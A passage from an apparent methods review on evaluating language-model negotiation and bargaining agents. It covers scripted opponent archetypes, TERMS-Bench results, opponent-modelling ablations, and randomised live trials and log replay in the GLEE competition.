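| All eleven archetypes equal | +0.238 | −0.251 |
| Hardliner alone gets the live hardline share | +0.233 | −0.409 |
| Hardliner, lowballer and deadline exploiter divide the live hardline share | +0.287 | −0.288 |

The agent plays the same games in every row. In negotiation, giving the hardliner the whole live share lowers the mean by 0.158, about seventeen times the standard error of 0.009. Dividing that share among three archetypes lowers the mean by 0.037. In bargaining, the same division raises the mean, because the three archetypes make up 27% of Arnold's suite but hardline players made up 11% of the live opponents.

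Even the live weights are rough. At least 68% of bargaining opponents fitted none of Zhang and colleagues' seven labels, so we know little about how to represent most of that pool. Their agents may also have met different opponents than other entrants did.

The choice of opponents seems to matter less in some pools. *SocialGym* (2026), a benchmark of language models in social games, recalculated each model's rating against the top three, middle four and bottom three models on its leaderboard, and the ratings changed little. But the opponents were all language models, which may be much more alike than scripted opponents such as a hardliner and a fair splitter.

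### Invented and copied archetypes

An archetype invented from theory is easy to understand and can represent opponents that have not yet appeared in live play, which makes it useful for finding weaknesses. In bargaining, for example, Arnold's three stubborn archetypes showed how little the agent earned from opponents that held out, without the agent losing hundreds of live games.

The drawback of scripted opponents is that the same person often writes both them and the agent, so they share assumptions. Arnold's agent divides money with Rubinstein's formula, and the rational archetype also plays the theoretical optimum. Good agreements between the two are therefore unsurprising, and they are weak evidence of how the agent would do against opponents that don't follow Rubinstein's theory.

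Arnold also based some archetypes on opponents that the agent had met in the competition. One was a bargainer that kept reversing direction and had misled the agent into a large concession. Another was a buyer that remembered the seller's record. After catching a single bluff, this buyer bought much less for the rest of the game, which cost the agent more than the bluff had gained.

Throughout the competition, Arnold responded to losses in recent games by writing an archetype that behaved like the opponent and a small automatic test that reproduced the problem. Arnold kept a fix only if it improved the overall result when the agent replayed completed games.

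A copied archetype represents real behaviour, but not how often it occurs. Arnold noticed these opponents because the agent had done badly against them, so a suite made only of such copies would be harder than the live pool. Copies also become outdated; Galat and Rizoiu's named opponents became noticeably harder to bargain with in 18 hours. Once a developer has used a copied archetype to design a fix, a good score against it shows that the fix works on that archetype, but not how the agent would do against the next unfamiliar opponent.

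Scripts can also supplement human data. *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games* (2023) describes simulated buyers that switch between several rules of thumb and make the right decision more often as the game goes on. A model trained on these simulated games as well as records of people playing against programs was more robust at predicting people's choices against programs it had not seen.

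### Opponents with a specified hidden type

When an agent gets a bad price from one of Arnold's archetypes, you can't tell from the score whether it misjudged the opponent or judged it correctly and made a poor offer. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses opponents that help separate these causes. Each opponent's hidden type consists of a reservation value, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent sees only prices and messages, while the evaluator knows the type and the full rule that turns it into behaviour.

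The opponent never accepts a price beyond its reservation value. Within that limit, it is more likely to accept if the offer is better, if it is more urgent or if the deadline is closer. When it makes a counteroffer, its next price is

new price = old price − λ × (old price − reservation value) + random error

A seller with a reservation value of $80 and a λ of 0.25 would follow an ask of $120 with one of about $110. Urgency raises λ, while an aggressive stance lowers it. A large recent concession by the agent also lowers λ, so the opponent then concedes less.

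The code sets each of the opponent's moves before a language model, GPT-5.2, writes the message, so the wording can't change the opponent's price or whether it accepts.

There are six families of opponent. The first four differ in whether the opponent responds mainly to its own hidden type or to the agent's recent moves, and in whether its messages reflect its stance or stay neutral. The fifth adds a lot of random variation to prices and messages, and the sixth is aggressive and applies pressure.

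Thirteen language models each played the same 1,800 seeded negotiations, with 100 for each combination of the six families and three situations: ordinary negotiations, negotiations with a more urgent opponent, and negotiations in which no deal could benefit both sides. Each set of 100 had equal numbers of games for each role and each opening side, so no model could gain from drawing the easier role more often.

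Unlike Arnold, they scored games with and without a zone of agreement separately. In games without one, twelve of the thirteen models never made a deal. In games with one, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini agreed at least 95% of the time, but the models' earnings differed widely. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached a deal in 99.9% of these games and took 52% of the available gain on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached one in 99.3% and took 69%. GPT-4o-mini took 19%, less than the 27% taken by a simple script that gave up 1% of its remaining room with each offer. Newer models have since replaced the leaders.

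The evaluator controls the messages separately from the prices, so the benchmark can show how the agent responds to words. All thirteen models earned less with messages that honestly reflected the opponent's stance than with neutral ones, although the better information should have helped them. The loss ranged from about 1% to 6% of the available gain and was statistically significant for nine models. The researchers suggest that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressure made them play badly.

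The researchers also measured how far each model fell short of a reference player that knows the simulator's rules and calculates the best move. They repeated the games after giving the model the correct probabilities for the opponent's type, then again after telling it the true type. This divides the shortfall into three parts:

reference − ordinary = (probabilities − ordinary) + (true type − probabilities) + (reference − true type)

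Each word stands for the average earnings in that condition. The first part of the shortfall comes from guessing poorly about the opponent, the second from remaining uncertainty, and the third from playing badly even with full information. For Claude Opus 4.6, the three parts were 18%, 53% and 29% of the shortfall. For GPT-4o-mini, the third part was 98%, so a better model of its opponent would have helped it very little.

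The reference player is imperfect because it uses a simplified grid of possible beliefs to keep the calculation manageable. When told the opponent's true type, Claude Opus 4.7 earned more than the reference player. These percentages are therefore better for finding a model's main weakness than for measuring it exactly.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the invented prices with data on 831 Amazon products. The ranking of eleven models stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The opponents still followed the same rules, so this tests whether the results hold for other prices but provides little evidence about other opponents. The researchers say that their opponent is not a model of human behaviour.

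### What a simulated score supports

A simulated score is strong evidence of how an agent performs against the opponents in the simulation. A developer can use it to check that a change hasn't broken the agent, to compare two versions under identical conditions, or to find a type of opponent that the agent handles badly. Arnold also used the suite to ablate the agent's opponent model. The archetypes don't need to appear in the same proportions as among live opponents for any of these uses, as long as the developer makes claims only about the archetypes.

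Predicting live results requires much more from a simulator. Arnold's agent had its lowest simulated average in negotiation and its highest in persuasion. In the competition, its peak ratings were in the opposite order, with 2,131 in negotiation, 1,996 in bargaining and 1,942 in persuasion. The two scales measure different things, so this doesn't prove that the simulator was wrong, but the simulated averages would not have predicted the agent's best game.

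More realistic opponents don't guarantee accurate results either. Srivastava and Aqlan fitted simulated opponents to their own game logs, but the loss from one rule change still appeared about twice as large in simulation as in live play.

Studies of customer-service agents have found similar problems with language models that simulate users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulators with 451 real users and reports that the simulators made the tasks too easy, which inflated the agents' success rates. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse than they were on hard ones.

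A researcher could test archetypes the same way as imitations of people, by checking whether agents rank in the same order against the archetypes as they did in live play. The agents should differ in style, since similar agents could keep the same order even in a poor simulation. The GLEE Competition produced suitable live results for hundreds of agents, but the agents' owners would have to share the code.

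## Testing whether opponent modelling helps

A bargainer who knows that the other side loses a lot from delay can hold out for more. Arnold's agent tries to infer such facts from an opponent's moves, using a different opponent model in each game family. Arnold used the ablation described earlier to test whether these models helped.

### What the agent estimates

In bargaining, the agent estimates the opponent's discount factor. It starts with equal weights on ten candidates, which average 0.819. For each candidate, Rubinstein's formula predicts the share that such an opponent would demand. After each real demand, the agent updates every weight:

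new weight = old weight × exp(−(predicted share − actual share)² / (2σ²))

With Arnold's σ of 0.08, a candidate whose prediction is 8 percentage points off keeps 61% of its weight, and one 24 points off keeps about 1%. The agent then rescales the weights to add up to one and uses the weighted average as its estimate.

In negotiation, the agent keeps a range of possible reservation values for the opponent and narrows it only when the opponent refuses a price. Arnold treats a refusal as firm evidence, so if a buyer refuses $110, the agent concludes that the product is worth less than that to the buyer. This is reasonable in the last round, but earlier on, a buyer who values the product at $120 may refuse $110 in the hope of paying $100. The agent doesn't use counteroffers, although they can be safer evidence. A buyer who offers $90 and never trades at a loss must value the product at $90 or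 more.

In persuasion, the agent has to decide as a buyer how far to trust the seller. It estimates the chance that its next purchase will be high quality as

(k × p + h) / (k + n)

where p is the chance of high quality that the game states, n is the number of purchases so far and h is how many of them were good. Arnold set k to 20, which gives the stated chance as much weight as 20 real purchases. If p is 0.5 and the first five purchases are all bad, the estimate falls only to 10/25, or 0.4.

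### How one offer misled the agent

A single demand from the live bargainer that kept reversing direction misled Arnold's agent into raising its estimate of the bargainer's discount factor from 0.819 to 0.92. The agent took the bargainer to be very patient, although the demands of such an erratic player are weak evidence of patience.

The jump is almost the same in a worked example where the agent's discount factor is 0.9, the game has no stated end, and the opponent demands 60% of the money.

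| Candidate discount factor | Demand it predicts | Weight before | Weight after | Weight after, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 10% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 10% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 10% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 10% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| 0.85 | 43% | 10% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 10% | 27.9% | 14.5% |
| 0.93 | 61% | 10% | 42.1% | 18.0% |
| 0.95 | 69% | 10% | 22.8% | 13.2% |
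| 0.97 | 79% | 10% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 10% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| **Estimate** | | **0.819** | **0.924** | **0.845** |

By Rubinstein's formula, the agent should demand 69% of the money from an opponent with a discount factor of 0.819, but only 45% from one with a factor of 0.924. If it demanded 45% from both, it would therefore get 24 percentage points less than it could from the first opponent.

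Arnold's remedy was shrinkage, which pulls the updated weights part of the way back to their previous values. The pull is 3/(3 + n), where n is the number of updates so far, including the current one, so it falls from 75% for the first offer to 60% for the second and 50% for the third. In the example, the estimate rises only to 0.845 and the agent still demands 65%. When an opponent with a hidden discount factor has barely lowered its demand over three offers, the agent counts the latest offer twice, because repetition makes the evidence stronger. After three consistent offers from a rational opponent, the current method cut the average error from 0.053 to 0.023, apparently compared with an earlier version that always pulled the weights back to their starting values.

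Shrinkage may have compensated for a poor starting point. GLEE's four discount factors average about 0.913, so an estimate of 0.92 was close to the game's average. The agent's starting average was too low mainly because it included 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which never occur in GLEE. With equal weights on GLEE's four values, the same demand for 60% would have moved the estimate from 0.913 to 0.921 without shrinkage.

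### Playing without the estimates

In the ablation, both versions of the agent played the eleven archetypes with the same seeds. The standard errors below are calculated from the spread of Arnold's scores, as if the two versions' games were independent.

| | With estimates | With fixed values | Gain from estimating | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | +0.238 | +0.234 | +0.004 | 0.003 |
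| Negotiation | −0.251 | −0.262 | +0.011 | 0.012 |
| Persuasion | +0.269 | +0.312 | −0.043 | 0.007 |

In persuasion, the agent did worse with its opponent model than without it. The loss is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gains in bargaining and negotiation are each about one standard error, and Arnold concludes that neither is measurable.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong. With common seeds, the true standard errors are probably smaller than those in the table. Calculating them would require the difference in each game, but Arnold's tables list only averages. Those averages are weak evidence that the estimates helped. In bargaining, the agent did better with the estimates against nine of the eleven archetypes, the same against one and worse against one. In negotiation, it did better against eight and worse against three.

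The bargaining model may well help, but only slightly. If the score is the share of the money after delay, a gain of 0.004 is worth $4 in a $1,000 game, and the upper end of the 95% range is about $10.

### Was the persuasion model insurance?

Arnold attributes the loss in persuasion to the trust model making the agent a cautious buyer. This caution leads to small losses against most sellers but prevents large ones against severe deceivers. The archetypes included too few such deceivers for the benefit to outweigh the small losses.

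Some of Arnold's live evidence supports this. An earlier version of the agent occasionally gave distrusted sellers another chance by buying from them. In a sample of 102 live games, only 4.2% of those purchases were high quality, compared with 76.3% of purchases from trusted sellers. Products in GLEE have at least a one-in-three chance of being high quality, so even a seller who recommends everything would deliver high quality at least a third of the time. The live pool may therefore have contained sellers worse than any in the suite, though the agent may also have bought some products that an honest seller had warned it about.

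But the detailed results count against the insurance explanation. The agent earned less with the trust model against all eleven archetypes, including the hardliner, which recommends every product, and the deceptive seller, which recommends half of the bad ones. If the trust model worked as insurance, it should have reduced losses against at least one of them.

The settings suggest another explanation, that the model was too slow to trust honest sellers. Suppose high quality has a 50% chance and is worth twice the price. After two good purchases the estimate is 12/22, so the expected value of the next product is 1.09 times the price. Arnold's agent also requires a 20% safety margin over the price. If it applies that margin here, it stops buying from a seller who has been honest both times. A large k also makes the agent slower to detect a deceiver, as in the example of the five bad purchases,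 so it's an odd choice for protection against bluffing.

To separate these explanations, Arnold could add sellers who deceive severely, such as one who builds trust for ten rounds and then recommends only bad products. Both versions of the agent would face these sellers as buyers, in the configurations where buying everything loses money. If the trust model helps there, it does provide insurance, but if it loses there too, it needs retuning.

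Whether the insurance is worth its price also depends on how common such sellers are. If they make up a share s of the pool, the model pays for itself when

s × gain against deceivers > (1 − s) × loss against everyone else

If 5% of sellers are deceivers, the gain per game against a deceiver has to be more than 19 times the loss per game against other sellers for modelling to help on average. Zhang and colleagues give a rough estimate of the share of deceivers in live play. Their label for opponents whose recommendations often conflicted with the evidence applied to 2.9% of all persuasion opponents, including buyers, who don't make recommendations.

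### Describing the opponent in live games

Arnold ran the ablation only against scripted opponents and did not measure what each model contributed in live play. Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of opponent model both in simulation and in the competition. Their agent computes a short description of the game so far, including how many offers the players have made and whether the opponent has stopped moving. An "aware" policy uses this description to choose a strategy, while a "blind" policy chooses without it.

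In simulation, the aware policy often made different choices, but it earned more only in negotiation. In persuasion, it changed the strategy in 63.9% of situations, yet its average score was almost exactly the same. In bargaining, it changed 10.5% of choices and lost 0.09 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14).

The live tests compared the policies in GLEE's adjusted percentiles, here multiplied by 100.

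| Live test | Aware games | Blind games | Aware minus blind | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 17 | 21 | +2.52 | −13.11 to +18.61 |
| Negotiation | 50 | 50 | +1.90 | −8.38 to +12.23 |
| Persuasion, first design | 46 | 34 | −1.51 | −12.98 to +10.20 |
| Persuasion, second design, first 334 games | 33 | 45 | +5.91 | −6.79 to +18.43 |
| Persuasion, second design, all 866 games | 93 | 101 | +7.31 | −0.43 to +15.02 |

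All five intervals include both zero and a gain of ten points, so these tests don't establish whether the description helped.

The samples are small because the researchers counted only games in which the platform had declared the opponent to be an AI agent and the opponent had already shown hardline behaviour. Only 38 of the 334 bargaining games they played qualified. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points, the team would need about 2,100 eligible games per policy, assuming percentiles are spread evenly. At the same rate of eligibility, they would have to play about 37,000 bargaining games. They had already collected almost 99,000 in fifteen days, so a large enough test was feasible.

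Another problem with the first persuasion design was that the agent might send the same generic message even when the aware policy selected a new strategy. In the second design, Zhang and colleagues therefore let the aware policy change the message or purchase directly. They checked that it did, and the two policies' responses differed in 57.6% of the 3,215 decisions where both were recorded.

This check is useful, but the aware policy in the second design also had its own rules for writing messages and deciding on purchases, so a gain could come from better rules rather than from knowing the opponent. The test also stopped at 866 of the 1,000 planned games. If the early results influenced the decision to stop, the interval that only just includes zero is less reliable than it looks.

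### Knowing what the other side wants

A more direct test is to tell the agent what its opponent wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, colour and warranty. Each side had its own priorities, and in some negotiations the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked summary of the other's priorities.

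This information should be useful. A seller who learns that the buyer cares most about getting a truck can agree to the truck and ask for a higher price in return. The table shows average scores in completed deals, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the best possible contract for that side.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
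|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the seller's score fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069. With 100 negotiations per row, the seller's fall could be due to chance, but the information is very unlikely to have helped the seller much. If each failed negotiation counts as zero, the buyer's average barely changes, from 0.57 to 0.56, and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. On this measure, the seller's information didn't help either side.

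The models' written reasoning reflected the information they had been given. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract the negotiators' beliefs about the other side from that reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' stated beliefs matched one of the seller's five main priorities and its direction, though sellers were slower to form accurate beliefs.

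The sellers' problem was in their offers, which tended to move towards what they believed the buyer wanted but usually gained nothing on the sellers' own main priorities. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. For sedans, the first price either side mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much the two sides cared about price did.

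The researchers then required both sides to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Among informed pairs, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the completed deals were no more efficient. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, which newer models have since replaced, so stronger negotiators may make better use of the same information.

### Reading an ablation that finds no effect

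Long before language models could bargain, researchers in automated negotiation were asking when opponent models help. In *Measuring the performance of online opponent models in automated bilateral negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2012) compared leading methods by how well agents did with them, and asked when they helped. *Predicting the Performance of Opponent Models* distinguishes measuring how well an agent does with a model from measuring how accurate the model is, and applies both measures to a large set of models. In *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues survey the field and give guidelines for choosing a measure for each type of model.

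An evaluator needs both measures to interpret an ablation like Arnold's. If an agent does equally well without its opponent model, the model's estimates may have been poor, or the agent may have failed to use good ones. The agent may also have seen too few moves to learn from, or the hidden value may make no difference against those opponents. Giving the agent the true value, as Cosentino and colleagues did in part, helps distinguish these cases.

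| Why the model made no difference | What happens when the agent gets the true value | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates were poor | The agent earns more | The estimates stay inaccurate even after many moves |
| The agent didn't use them well | The agent earns no more | A player that calculates the best reply to the true value does earn more |
| The agent saw too few moves | The agent earns more | The estimates improve with longer games or repeated meetings |
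| The value doesn't matter against these opponents | The agent earns no more | The player that calculates the best reply earns no more either |

An evaluator can also give the agent a deliberately wrong value. If its moves stay the same, it is ignoring the estimate. If its moves change but its earnings don't rise even with the true value, as with Cosentino and colleagues' sellers, it is using the information badly. TERMS-Bench used comparisons like those in the table to trace almost all of GPT-4o-mini's shortfall to poor play.

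In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) found the opposite problem in a simpler game, where GPT-5.4 could use information about what its opponent expected but couldn't reliably infer it. A hider and a seeker each choose one of two places. The seeker wins if they choose the same one, and otherwise the hider wins. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew exactly what each one expected the other player to do. They had GPT-5.4 estimate that expectation from past moves, predict the opponent's next move and choose a reply. The model picked the best reply in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers replaced its estimate with the true expectation, the figure rose to 96.3%. Using that information is far easier with two possible moves, though, than when trading concessions over ten terms of a car sale.

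In that game, an agent can also play perfectly with a bad opponent model, so its earnings are a poor measure of the model's accuracy. If the opponent will choose the first place with a probability of 0.9, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.9 lead to the same best reply.

Several of these explanations probably apply to Arnold's bargaining model at once. Most of the archetypes don't base their demands on a discount factor, so the agent learns little about them by estimating one. Even against the rational archetype, which follows the theory, the estimates raised the average only from 0.465 to 0.467. The agent's other rules also limit how much the estimate can change its offers. In some games it opens with an even split regardless of the estimate, and in games without a stated end it keeps its proposals between 30% and 70%.

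Short games also give an agent little to learn from. Srivastava and Aqlan report that two of their agents finished about half of their bargaining games in the first round, when the opponent has made at most one offer. Arnold's shrinkage would remove three-quarters of what the agent learned from that offer.

Repeated meetings could help if the opponent stays the same. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tested this in a simulation in which six countries negotiate tariffs and trade. The agent played 20 episodes in a row against the same type of opponent. One version kept its memories, opponent profiles and strategy notes between episodes, and another started afresh each time. Both began at about 58 points on an index of economic health, but over the last three episodes the first averaged 73.2 and the second 65.2. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the profiles, since the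 first version kept all three kinds of record. In a separate ablation, adding opponent profiles to an agent that already had a memory raised its score from 55.3 to 59.0, but the researchers note that each part's contribution may depend on the order in which they add the parts.

In a live pool, opponents change while the agent is learning about them. Galat and Rizoiu used a bargaining model that estimated the value of refusing an offer based on what the offer was. They dropped the model after a live trial showed no improvement. They had collected its data while the pool was getting tougher, so the model undervalued refusing and the agent accepted offers too readily. More data of that kind would not have fixed the estimates.

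The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the opponent model. If a fixed value already fits the whole pool well, estimating a value for each opponent adds less. In replayed games, Srivastava and Aqlan's rules tying bargaining demands and acceptances to typical payoffs in the pool and to fixed limits added 274 to 330 rating points per game. Most of those rules require no knowledge of the particular opponent. A demanding test of Arnold's bargaining model would therefore compare it with a fixed discount factor of about 0.91, the average in GLEE, as well as with the agent's starting average of 0.819.

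## Randomised trials and replay in a live pool

A developer who has changed an agent's bargaining rules will naturally compare its results before and after the change. In a live pool the opponents change as well, so

measured difference = effect of the new rules + drift of the pool

Drift in the pool can easily be larger than the effect of the change being tested. Galat and Rizoiu saw their opponents' acceptance rate fall from 45% to 33% over 18 hours. If a developer had introduced a message during that time that raised acceptance by 5 percentage points, the rate would still have fallen to 38%, and the message would have looked harmful in a before-and-after comparison.

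Developers can also credit a change with a gain it didn't cause. Around their 240th revision, while Fu and colleagues were adding new bargaining features, their agent's bargaining rating rose by 107 points over 267 games. But over about the same number of games, its negotiation rating rose by 147 points and its persuasion rating by 140. New bargaining code can't raise a persuasion rating, so at least some of these gains had another cause, such as other edits or a change in the pool.

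Medical researchers have the same problem in platform trials, where new treatments join over time and share one control group. Some control patients took part before a given treatment joined. Including them makes the sample larger, but *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* explains that it can bias the comparison if ordinary care or the mix of patients has changed since. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* notes that including them increases a trial's power but can also produce more false positives. A GLEE entrant with thousands of old games faces the same trade-off.

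Entrants in the competition used two main remedies. Some played the old and new policies in the same pool at the same time, and some reran both policies on the same recorded games.

### Assigning policies game by game

Galat and Rizoiu protected their main agent, Milton, by running most of their experiments on four other agents. The GLEE Competition ranks an account by its best agent, so failed experiments on the others did not lower the account's rank.

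Before the first move of each game, their program applied a hash function to the game's server-issued identifier, producing a number that looks random but is always the same for the same identifier. With two policies, for example, an even number could select the old one and an odd number the new one. A program that crashes and restarts mid-game therefore picks the same policy again, and the team can't steer easy games towards its favourite. Both policies are also used in about equal proportions at every hour, so drift in the pool affects both averages and largely cancels out of the difference.

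The team compared the policies by the adjusted percentiles that they had worked out for each game, not by the running rating.

A new policy reached Milton through this route only if it passed five preset gates:

- The 95% interval for its overall gain was above zero.
- It did not do significantly worse in either role.
- No configuration with at least 80 games per policy showed a loss of more than 0.02.
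- The newest 12 hours of data pointed in the same direction as the whole.
- The policy made no invalid moves.

The 12-hour gate guards against a gain that opponents in the pool have already learned to resist. The gate for single configurations would, by chance, fail about a third of changes that made no difference in the configuration tested. This is because, with 80 games per policy, the standard error of the difference is about 0.046 if percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

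The table gives the bargaining and negotiation results.

| Change | Games, old policy | Games, new policy | Gain in adjusted percentile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pricing in negotiation | 10,595 | 10,573 | +0.071 | 0.064 to 0.077 |
| – as buyer | 5,355 | 5,316 | +0.095 | 0.086 to 0.104 |
| – as seller | 5,240 | 5,257 | +0.046 | 0.036 to 0.056 |
| New estimate of the value of refusing in bargaining | 1,097 | 1,165 | −0.022 | −0.043 to 0.000 |
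| Cap on Milton's bargaining demands | 232 | 234 | −0.028 | −0.080 to 0.024 |

Learned pricing uses past games to estimate how likely opponents are to accept each price and what payoff would follow, then chooses a price based on those estimates. Its gain of 0.071 corresponds to about 570 points on the game-rating scale. Most of the gain came from games in which both valuations were public. Where valuations were hidden, the new prices did no better than the old schedule, so Milton kept the old schedule for games with hidden valuations and several rounds.

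The 570-point gain is relative to the old policy, not to the field. Milton's negotiation rating closed at 2,026, only just above the middle of the scale.

The new estimate of the value of refusing probably did some harm in the trial, since the interval for its effect runs from a loss of 344 rating points to zero. The estimate came from data collected while the pool was getting tougher. It failed to beat a simpler policy that quickly discounted old evidence.

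Galat and Rizoiu found in 7,282 offers that the top three bargaining agents asked for about 57% of the money in opening offers and about 58% in counteroffers. To copy those agents, they capped Milton's demands at the same levels. With the cap, Milton reached deals in 3.8 rounds on average instead of 4.5, but its share of the money hardly changed. Dropping the cap was a reasonable default, though the trial was too small to rule out that the cap modestly improved Milton's percentile.

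Zhang and colleagues balanced their live tests more tightly. They ran games in pairs across two parallel lanes, with one policy in each lane, and swapped the policies between lanes according to a fixed rule. To preserve this arrangement, they resampled whole pairs when calculating intervals. The pairing controls for the time of play, but the two games in a pair still have different opponents and configurations.

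A live trial also needs about 26,000 games in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentile point, which is worth 80 rating points. Arnold's agent had played fewer than 9,000 games across all three families when its ratings peaked.

### Running replicas side by side

Srivastava and Aqlan had enough games, and they assigned policies by agent instead of by game. For 45 hours in late August, three copies of their agent each played one game family with modified rules and the other two families with the usual rules. So in bargaining, one copy used modified rules and two used the usual rules, and each copy played about 8,000 games.

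When it moved first in a bargaining game, the modified copy always opened with an even split. It also accepted lower early offers, down to a level that three-quarters of players in the public records had beaten. It lost 188 ± 60 rating points per game compared with the usual rules, or a little over two percentile points. The two identical copies differed by 19 ± 74 points.

Comparing identical copies checks the method. If two agents with the same rules had differed by 150 points, a loss of 188 would have meant little. The average result per game was a much steadier measure than the final bargaining ratings, which were 244 points apart for the two copies.

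When policies are assigned by agent, the copies may meet different opponents, a problem that hashing avoids. Here the modified copy finished 66% of its games in the first round, compared with about half for the others, which may have changed who it met next. Srivastava and Aqlan therefore also compared results against the same named opponents. The loss in that comparison was 207 ± 76 points, so a different mix of opponents probably doesn't explain it.

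Some groups of games were exceptions to the average result. In games where both discount factors were public and the opponent was more patient than the agent, or nearly as patient, opponents accepted 46% of the modified copy's opening offers and 15% of the usual ones. In a group of games with hidden discount factors, the rates were 78% and 58%. Srivastava and Aqlan kept the even split only for these two groups. Acceptance later fell to 33% in the first group and 74% in the second. Some decline is normal when a developer picks the groups that did best, because part of their lead was luck. Changes in the pool may also have contributed.

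The modified negotiation and persuasion rules changed several things at once, so the team drew no conclusions about the size of their effects.

### Replaying logged games

A live pool can't produce the same game twice, so replay runs a changed policy through logged games, using the opponents' recorded moves for as long as they still apply.

The simplest form of replay is to go back to one bad game. The model that revised Fu and colleagues' agent did this often in the early stages. In one game, the agent refused 44% of the money in the first round, then accepted the same share in the seventh. The next version of the agent accepted any offer of 43% or more through round six. A patch like this fixes that one game but doesn't account for games in which refusing 44% led to a better offer.

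Srivastava and Aqlan replayed 4,000 of their main agent's bargaining games from each of three periods (22–24, 25–27 and 28–30 August). Each set is a frozen snapshot of the pool, so every version of the policy meets the same opponents and drift within a period can't favour one version. A result that holds in all three periods doesn't depend on a single state of the pool.

#### Filling the gaps in the log

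A changed policy soon makes an offer that the opponent never saw. If the opponent refused 40% of the money and later accepted 46%, it's reasonable to assume that it would also have refused 38% and accepted 50%, but the log doesn't show whether it would have accepted 43%.

Srivastava and Aqlan assumed that each opponent has a single threshold for the whole game and accepts any share above it. They estimated the thresholds from the accepted and refused offers, using a curve on which the chance of accepting a share s is

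1 / (1 + exp(−(s − μ)/σ))

Here μ is the typical threshold in that kind of game, and σ measures how widely thresholds vary. The value of μ depends on features such as the opponent's type, role and discount factor. Each game counts once, however many offers the opponent refused, so one stubborn opponent in a long game doesn't dominate the fit.

With μ at 0.51 and σ at 0.05, about 17% of all opponents would accept an offer of 43%. But this opponent's threshold must lie between 40% and 46%, and about 40% of opponents in that range would accept. The replay draws the threshold from that range, so the offer has about a 40% chance of being accepted.

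The fitted thresholds are far from equilibrium play. In one setting with a known last round, the median threshold was about 51% of the money for AI agents that lost nothing by waiting, and 28% for those that lost 20% of their money's value each round. Under Rubinstein's formula, which assumes no last round, the same two players would hold out for 100% and 17%.

Of the 19,454 opponents that both accepted and refused offers, 93.1% fitted a single threshold. This is weaker evidence of fixed standards than it seems, because an opponent whose standards changed during the game would usually fit a single threshold too. The agent's rules normally raised each new offer above any share the opponent had refused, and an acceptance ended the game, so the accepted offer was usually the highest.

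#### What the replay found

The most important result concerns the limits on the agent's demands. The agent calculated the most it would ask for as

min(max(min(e, 0.70), p, 0.52), 0.80)

where e is its equilibrium share of the money and p is a target taken from payoffs in the pool. If e is 0.38 and p is 0.55, for example, the agent asks for at most 55%. Pool data and equilibrium shares also limited which offers it accepted. A second group of rules acted as safeguards, such as minimum offers to each type of opponent and a lower standard for accepting deals late in a long game.

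The table shows how the rating per game changed when Srivastava and Aqlan removed each group. The figures in brackets show how much of that change came from replays that took every opponent move from the log.

| Rules removed | 22–24 August | 25–27 August | 28–30 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits from pool data and equilibrium | −281 (−251) | −274 (−353) | −330 (−429) |
| Other safeguards | −1,130 (+43) | −939 (+3) | −1,020 (0) |

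The limits were worth 274 to 330 points, and the log alone supports a loss of similar size. The final policy had learned from some of the games in the first two periods, which could have inflated its results there. It had not learned from any games in the last period, where the loss was the largest of the three.

The log does not support the apparent tripling of the safeguards' value, because nearly all of the loss comes from invented moves by opponents that stop conceding. Once a replayed opponent runs out of logged offers, it concedes at most another 1.7% of the money and then nothing more. Without safeguards, the agent kept refusing such opponents and ended about a third of replays without a deal. Real opponents might eventually have conceded more, so the safeguards could be worth anywhere between very little and 1,000 points.

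On part of the last snapshot, removing the fixed numerical limits barely changed the agent's score (+4 ± 17 points), and removing the pool data lowered it by 88 ± 28. Removing both lowered it by 343 ± 54. Each set of rules could largely make up for the loss of the other, so removing only one at a time would have made the limits look unimportant.

### Opponents that cannot react

In one of two checks on the replay, Srivastava and Aqlan replayed the final policy on games it had actually played. The result differed from the log by −0.2 ± 2.6 points. The log determined 99.9% of the opponents' decisions, so this check tests whether the software reconstructs games correctly but provides almost no evidence about the fitted thresholds.

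They also replayed the even-split rules from the live experiment and estimated a loss of 379 ± 38 points in one period and 356 ± 37 in another, about double the live estimate of 188 ± 60. The replay estimates were therefore in the right direction but probably too large. The comparison isn't exact, because the replay's baseline was a later and perhaps stronger version of the agent.

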